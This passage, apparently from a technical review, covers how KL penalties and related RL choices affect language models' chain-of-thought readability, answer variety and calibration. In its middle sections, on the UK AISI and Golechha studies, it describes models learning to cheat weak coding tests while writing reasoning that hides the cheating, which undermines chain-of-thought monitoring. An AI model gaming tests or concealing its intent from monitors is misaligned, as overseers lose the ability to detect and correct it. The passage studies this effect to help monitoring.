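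Without readability scores for the untrained models, we also can't tell whether the gap arose because RLVR made the reasoning worse or because supervised fine-tuning on clear, short solutions improved it. The published examples of RLVR reasoning are clumsy but mostly easy to read. Llama restates the facts of a problem at length, and in one case it mislabels the price of grooming a dog as the cost of the dog. Restating facts may also delay the final calculation, which would make the answer harder to guess from a fragment.

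When models trained from other seeds did the guessing, accuracy was again lower among the RLVR versions of Llama and Gemma than among the supervised versions. Qwen showed the opposite pattern. For Llama and Gemma, each RLVR run seems to have produced its own habits, so even a model trained the same way might be an unreliable monitor.

Sullivan and Koller list no KL coefficient among their settings, and standard DAPO has no KL penalty. The runs therefore can't show whether a penalty would have kept the reasoning readable.

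The trained models did use their reasoning. When Sullivan and Koller replaced a model's chain of thought with one of similar length from another problem, its original answer became less likely on average, for every model and training method. Reasoning can apparently still affect the answer after it becomes harder to read. It can also stop describing what the model does while remaining readable.

### A KL penalty that hid cheating

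Golechha, Black and Bloom reported this second kind of change in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* in March 2026. They used RL to train open models on programming problems whose tests had known weaknesses. With a KL penalty of β = 0.02, Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters still learned to cheat, but they more often wrote reasoning about solving the problem properly before cheating. Because they had only two comparisons, the researchers did not claim that the penalty was the cause.

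All three work at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which published their follow-up, *Preliminary investigation*, in June 2026. The prompt described the weaknesses and asked the model not to exploit them. The model solved fewer than 2% of the problems honestly, so cheating was almost the only way to pass the tests and earn the main reward. The runs with and without a KL penalty were otherwise identical. A language model judged whether the reasoning matched the output, and a mismatch in either direction counted as unfaithful.

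| Model | Seeds | No penalty | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-32B | 3 | Reasoning mostly faithful | Consistently less faithful |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1 | About 70% unfaithful | Nearly 100% unfaithful |

The penalty made up only 2% to 3% of the loss. It held the models' reasoning near the reference model's usual wording but did not stop them from cheating. The KL on reasoning tokens was much lower when the reasoning was unfaithful than in runs that rewarded faithful reasoning.

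UK AISI's favoured explanation is that the reward makes the model likely to discuss cheating, while the KL penalty suppresses that discussion because the reference model rarely writes it. The cheating survives because the model can cheat without discussing it. Memorisation may help it do this, since the same few tricks worked on every problem. But memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because the Olmo runs without a penalty used the same problems and their reasoning stayed faithful.

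This kind of mismatch can occur without a KL penalty, as the 70% figure for Qwen shows. In one of the March experiments, Golechha and colleagues taught Olmo-32B about the weaknesses through synthetic documents. The model then cheated without mentioning it, apparently with the KL coefficient β set to zero.

### The same wording with a different meaning

The formula for π* shows how a penalty can preserve how reasoning looks without preserving its link to action. Suppose the reference model's reasoning looks ordinary in 99.9% of responses, and the model cheats in 1 in 1,000 of those. In the other 0.1%, it discusses cheating in its reasoning and then cheats half the time. Cheating earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0.

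| | Reference model | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that cheat | 0.15% | 97% |
| Reasoning that looks ordinary | 99.9% | 68% |
| Chance of cheating after ordinary reasoning | 0.1% | 96% |
| Share of cheating responses with ordinary reasoning | 67% | 67% |

At the optimum, most of the reasoning still looks ordinary, but a reader can no longer take that as a sign that the model won't cheat. Cheating now nearly always follows ordinary reasoning, whereas before training it very rarely did.

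The last row stays the same because all cheating responses earn equal rewards, and the KL penalty's main guarantee is that equally rewarded responses keep exactly their relative proportions. Here that preserves a mismatch that was too rare to matter in the reference model. Someone who checked only the style of the reasoning would conclude that the penalty had worked fairly well.

### Penalising some tokens and not others

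The example also helps to show which tokens a developer should penalise. The KL of a whole response splits into the KL of the reasoning and the KL of the output given that reasoning. For two policies that always cheat, the parts are:

| Reasoning before cheating | KL from reasoning | KL from output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ordinary | 0.001 nats | 6.9 nats | 6.9 nats |
| Always discusses cheating | 6.9 nats | 0.7 nats | 7.6 nats |

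Over the whole response, a policy that discusses its cheating has only 0.7 nats more KL than one that hides it. But UK AISI put the penalty in the loss, where the discussion of cheating isn't credited with lowering the KL of the later cheating. The penalty may therefore favour ordinary reasoning much more strongly than the true KL would. That could explain why the penalty increased the mismatch in UK AISI's runs, whereas under the formula for π* the mismatch would only have stayed at the reference model's level. Putting the penalty in the reward would test this explanation, but UK AISI did not try it.

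Long reasoning adds to the imbalance, for the same reason that a penalty can restrain a model's style more than its plans. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) derives this effect for a policy that alternates between writing text and deciding whether to stop. A long chain of thought followed by a brief decision to cheat has the same structure.

When UK AISI applied the penalty only to the output, the rate of unfaithful reasoning roughly halved, but about half of the reasoning was still unfaithful. This is a little puzzling, because Olmo was mostly faithful with no penalty. Perhaps the output penalty still affected the reasoning through the shared weights.

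By the figures in the table, a penalty on the output alone should favour a policy that discusses its cheating, which incurs 0.7 nats, over one that doesn't, which incurs 6.9. But only a penalty in the reward could directly push the reasoning this way, and UK AISI put its penalty in the loss.

Leaving the reasoning out of the penalty also means that no term keeps its language close to the reference model's. UK AISI warns that dropping the penalty altogether could make reasoning less readable. Dropping it from the reasoning alone could have the same effect. A developer may have to protect readability another way, such as with DeepSeek's language reward.

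Developers can also restrict ordinary rewards to some tokens. In the last stage of training R1, DeepSeek-AI scored helpfulness on the final summary alone, to interfere less with the reasoning. It scored harmlessness on the whole response, including the reasoning, so the harmlessness score put direct pressure on what the model wrote there.

### When pressure on the reasoning is harmful

Rewarding a model's reasoning text doesn't always make it harder to monitor. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) divides the reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the reasoning text. The two parts conflict if reasoning text that describes the thinking needed for a good output cannot score well. In experiments on hiding a flaw in code and on tracking coin flips, monitoring became much less effective when the rewards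 conflicted and stayed effective when they did not.

DeepSeek's language reward passes this test, because a model can describe any plan in a single language. UK AISI argues that a KL penalty acts as a hidden reward on the reasoning text, and that it can fail the test when the output reward favours an action the reference model rarely discusses. The penalty should do little harm when a model solves mathematics problems honestly, because the reference model already writes the kind of reasoning they need.

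Kaufmann and colleagues mainly consider tasks that require the model to reason in writing. If a model has to reason in writing to work out how to cheat, the output reward itself encourages it to write about cheating. But UK AISI found that three commercial models could almost always identify known weaknesses in test environments without written reasoning, so developers can't rely on this effect to keep cheating visible.

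UK AISI also tried including faithfulness in the reward. The policy gained 4 points for passing the tests and lost 0.5 if its reasoning didn't match its output. With the KL penalty still in place, the reasoning became almost entirely faithful, but the policy kept cheating. The same language model scored the mismatch during training and measured the result, so the policy may partly have learned to satisfy that judge.

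The models that described their cheating also showed about three times as much misaligned behaviour in separate tests, both when UK AISI removed the KL penalty and when it rewarded faithfulness. UK AISI suggests that a model learns a broader lesson from cheating when it also writes about it. Another possibility, which Golechha and colleagues raised in March, is that misalignment is harder to detect in models whose reasoning doesn't reveal their aims.

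UK AISI calls the work preliminary and is unsure how much it matters for commercial training. The experiments used a few simple tricks that worked on every problem, and stronger models may already reason more faithfully. Developers may also filter out tasks that allow cheating, and many no longer use a KL penalty. The measurements depend on a judge, and UK AISI doesn't report checking the judge's verdicts against human labels. Still, the effect appeared in every Olmo seed and in a second model family, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

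UK AISI therefore asks companies that claim not to train on the chain of thought to disclose whether they use KL penalties or other indirect pressures on it. On-policy distillation is another such pressure, because it trains a model to match a teacher's token probabilities on responses the model itself generated.

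## Do these methods keep a model's answers varied and its confidence calibrated?

A reward that grades responses one at a time doesn't measure variety or calibration, because both are properties of the whole distribution of a model's answers. A model may write a good proof even if it writes the same one every time. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. This confidence can be the probability the model assigns to an answer or a level of confidence it states in words.

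Researchers noticed the loss of variety before RLVR became common. According to Tomihari, Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that RLHF made models generalise better to unfamiliar inputs but substantially reduced the variety of their outputs. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that they compared RLHF models with supervised fine-tuned ones.

For reasoning models, the usual evidence is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time. Its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@16 is 99.7%. If training makes the model always solve one problem and never the other, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@16 falls to 50%.

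With a 0/1 reward, the KL-regularised optimum π* succeeds at least as often as the reference model on every training prompt and keeps the reference's proportions among correct answers, so pass@k can't fall on those prompts. Yet trained models often do worse than their starting models at large k. Several compatible explanations apply to different kinds of training.

### Tied policies without a penalty

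Dymetman points out that, without a KL penalty, every policy that is always correct earns the same average reward. The outcome therefore depends on the path training takes, which tends to favour narrow policies. When a response earns a positive reward, the update makes that response more likely, and the policy mostly samples responses that were already likely. Tomihari offers this as a possible explanation for lost variety, and found that entropy fell during RL.

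Training also has few chances to reinforce rare correct answers. A correct solution with a probability of one in 1,000 appears in about one of every 63 groups of 16 responses. When it doesn't appear, the update can reinforce only other responses.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. The updates do create this pressure, but the objective itself allows collapse without favouring it.

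### When the optimum itself is narrow

Adding a penalty removes the tie, but the resulting optimum can be narrow too. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare any two responses under π*:

ln [ π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) ] = ln [ π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) ] + [ r(y₁) − r(y₂) ] / β

If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimal policy with a KL coefficient of β = 0.01 is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to give the higher-reward answer. At β = 0.001, a common setting, the factor is about 2.7 × 10⁴³. Whether this matters depends on what the 0.1 represents. If one program passes one more test in ten than another, the developer probably wants the preference. If a reward model scores one of two equally good poems 0.1 higher, the optimal policy almost never writes the other.

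The formula also gives the β at which two responses become equally likely. In a small simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one response had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference, and another had 1.0 and −5.95. The preference should switch at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10. The optimum gives both responses a substantial share of the probability only near that value.

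*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimal policy π* gives a nonzero probability to every response the reference model could produce. This proof and the seemingly contrary result above are both correct, but they define collapse differently. Under the proof's definition, a response is preserved even if its probability is 10⁻⁴³, which is too low for any user ever to see it.

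### Equal rewards and a lopsided reference

Strictly equal rewards rule out that kind of narrowing. GX-Chen and colleagues still count this case as a cause of collapse, because π* never raises the probability of a rare correct answer relative to a common one, however small β is. But this preserves an existing lack of variety rather than reducing variety.

The main test of this case used Qwen2.5-3B. The prompt asked for a random choice between 1 and 2, and either answer earned a reward of 1 if it was formatted correctly. Across a range of β values and several random seeds, all but one run with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving only one answer. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already preferred.

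The runs that settled on 2 must have missed the optimum, where 1 would have stayed the more likely answer, in the same proportion as before training. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), a summary of the conference version, describes collapse as the natural result of correctly matching the optimum, so these runs can't be examples of the collapse it describes.

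### Missing an optimum within reach

Dymetman's three-symbol example, described earlier, shows how this can happen. As β shrank, the restricted policy's entropy fell from about 3.1 nats to 0.04, compared with about 2.0 for the filtered model. Dymetman then removed the restriction, so that the policy could represent the filtered model exactly. Gradient training from the reference model still collapsed at small β, even with exact gradients, which have no sampling noise. The early gradient towards correct answers was so steep that the policy became nearly deterministic before the penalty could spread its probability out again.

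Starting instead from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. This suggests lowering β gradually, though Dymetman did not pursue the idea, and a toy problem with 27 sequences is weak evidence for it.

### Questions the model can't tell apart

Pass@k can also fall because the model is unsure which answer is right. Suppose each question in a set has two possible answers, the one that looks likelier is right 70% of the time, and the model can't tell which questions are the exceptions. A calibrated reference model gives the likelier answer in 70% of its attempts at each question, so 58% of its attempts are right. If it always gave the likelier answer, 70% would be right.

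Always giving the more likely answer therefore earns the most reward on average. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy that treats these questions alike multiplies the odds of that answer by e^{0.4/β}, because the two answers' average rewards differ by 0.4.

| | Probability of the likelier answer | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70% | 58% | 99.9% |
| β = 1 | 78% | 61% | 99% |
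| β = 0.1 | 99% | 70% | 74% |

Researchers report the pattern in the last row, where the model does better with one attempt and worse with sixteen. The model has stopped offering different answers when it tries again, though it hasn't lost any correct solutions that it could recognise as correct. This hurts anyone who can check many attempts and keep the best.

### Changing the direction of the penalty

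Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that the reverse KL drives the policy towards a single kind of solution. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL database queries, then tested it on similar queries (Bird), on a different set of databases (Spider) and on mathematics. The mathematics figure averages pass@k over six tests, with k between 8 and 64. All figures are percentages.

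| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

(The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric relative of the KL.)

On the trained task, forward and reverse KL penalties recovered nearly the same share of the pass@16 that plain GRPO lost, a little over half. Forward KL did better only on the other tasks. These results fit the argument by GX-Chen and colleagues that the penalty's direction affects variety less than its strength and the rewards do.

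The two penalties differed in more than direction. Li and colleagues applied the forward KL only to problems that the starting model had solved in at least six of eight attempts. They sampled its correct answers to these problems in advance and trained the policy to keep them likely, which amounts to replay. The harder problems had no penalty. The forward KL's advantage on other tasks may therefore come from replaying correct answers. A reverse KL on the same easy problems would have been a fairer comparison.

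The reverse KL did worse in mathematics than no penalty, which is odd because it is meant to limit drift. Nearly two thirds of the gap comes from two short contests, where the difference is five problems. The reverse KL also did worse than no penalty when Llama was trained on mathematics (49.6 against 51.8), but slightly better with Qwen2.5-Math-7B (68.0 against 67.7). Qwen's average rose above its starting value of 65.4 under every method, so RL doesn't always reduce pass@k.

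The penalty's effect depends heavily on how many problems it covers. When Li and colleagues applied the Jensen–Shannon penalty to every problem, pass@16 on Bird reached 76.6%, above the starting model, but single-attempt accuracy fell to 57.4%, below plain GRPO. Restricting the penalty to problems the model had solved in all eight attempts, which made up 8% of the data, gave 73.5% pass@16 and 61.4% single-attempt accuracy. They recommend the restricted version, which looks like a good trade-off.

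### A newer reference

*DyJR* (2026) replays recent responses instead of the starting model's. With the amount of replay held constant, it averaged 34.1 over six test scores, compared with 31.7 when the reference stayed fixed and 29.8 for GRPO. A forward KL to the recent responses gave 32.5, and a reverse KL gave 29.4. A plain entropy bonus gave 29.7, no better than GRPO, perhaps because it encourages any unlikely token, including wrong ones.

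More recent responses consistently gave better results. Doubling the window of past training from which the method drew its responses lowered the average test score to 32.9, and widening it eightfold lowered the score to 30.9. But test scores are indirect evidence about variety, and a recent reference can't bring back solutions that the policy dropped before the window began.

NVIDIA measured entropy directly during a long training run in which it reset the reference model several times. *Scaling Up RL* reports that sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, only delayed the fall in entropy. Two changes taken from DAPO helped slow it. One set a looser clipping limit for increases in a token's probability than for decreases, and the other dropped problems that the model always or never solved. A KL penalty was more effective and more stable than these methods.

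It is surprising that β = 0.0001 could do this. One possible reason is that the k3 estimator very strongly raises the probability of tokens that have become extremely unlikely, which could keep some of them in use even with a tiny coefficient. Entropy is also only a rough measure of useful variety, since it rises just as readily when a model rambles.

### Rewarding rare correct answers

A developer who wants more variety than the reference model has must change the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues pick one good response z as an anchor and give every other good response y the reward

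r(z) + β ln [ π_ref(z)/π_ref(y) ]

This cancels the reference model's preference, so all good responses become equally likely at the optimum. If the reference prefers one correct answer to another by 9 to 1 and β = 0.1, the rarer one gets a bonus of 0.22. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs then gave the two answers almost equally often.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each reward by the policy's own probability of that outcome. If training treats the scaled reward as a constant, the average update is Σ r(o) ∇ln π(o), which pushes the policy towards giving each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. A KL penalty can then pull the policy part of the way back to the reference model without having to prevent collapse.

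Giving every good response equal probability could unintentionally reward length when responses are long text. Longer responses have lower probabilities simply because they contain more tokens. If each extra token lowers the log-probability by half a nat, the anchor formula gives a response that is 100 tokens longer an extra 0.5 in reward at β = 0.01.

The results on ordinary chat also depend on the measure of variety. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model with GRPO, variety of wording rose from 0.413 to 0.497 while variety of meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193. The forward-KL version of their method raised the average number of functionally distinct answers from 4.01 to 4.62 but left variety of meaning at 0.193. In one of their drug-design tasks, this version found more high-scoring molecules than the standard method (6,834 against 6,569) but fewer structurally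 distinct groups (59 against 67).

### Calibration

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, notes that pretrained models often give well-calibrated probabilities and that RLHF models may lose this calibration. In the best-known case, OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely, but much less closely after post-training.

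The two-answer example above suggests a reason. At β = 0.1, the model gives the likelier answer a probability of 99% but is still right only 70% of the time. Implied confidence isn't quite unrewarded here, because an overconfident policy earns more than a calibrated one. A KL penalty limits this overconfidence only if it is strong. To keep the likelier answer's probability below 80%, β would have to be above about 0.74, far more than developers use.

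When a checker grades only the final answer, the reward doesn't depend on how confident the model says it is. Suppose half of the reference model's responses to a problem sound sure and are right 90% of the time, while the other half sound unsure and are right 50% of the time. At β = 0.2, the optimal policy is right more than 99% of the time in both cases, so readers can no longer learn much from the wording about whether an answer is right. Unsure responses also fall from 50% to 36% of the total, because they were wrong more often under the reference model. If the trained model also sounds sure more often on new problems without being more accurate on them, it will be overconfident there.

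A penalty may not preserve calibration even when it preserves wording, because calibration depends on both confidence and accuracy, and RL is supposed to change accuracy. The experiments above on the direction and strength of penalties measured variety and accuracy, so they don't show how much calibration a penalty preserves in practice.

Pretraining-data mixing has a stronger theoretical basis for preserving calibration. The next-token loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies in the text, so training on it directly encourages calibration, though only on text like the replayed documents. That protection could be narrow, since in the InstructGPT bias tests described earlier, mixing lost its effect once the prompt opened with an instruction.

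A developer can also score the confidence a model states. For example, they can subtract from the reward the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average penalty is then smallest when the model states its true chance of being right.
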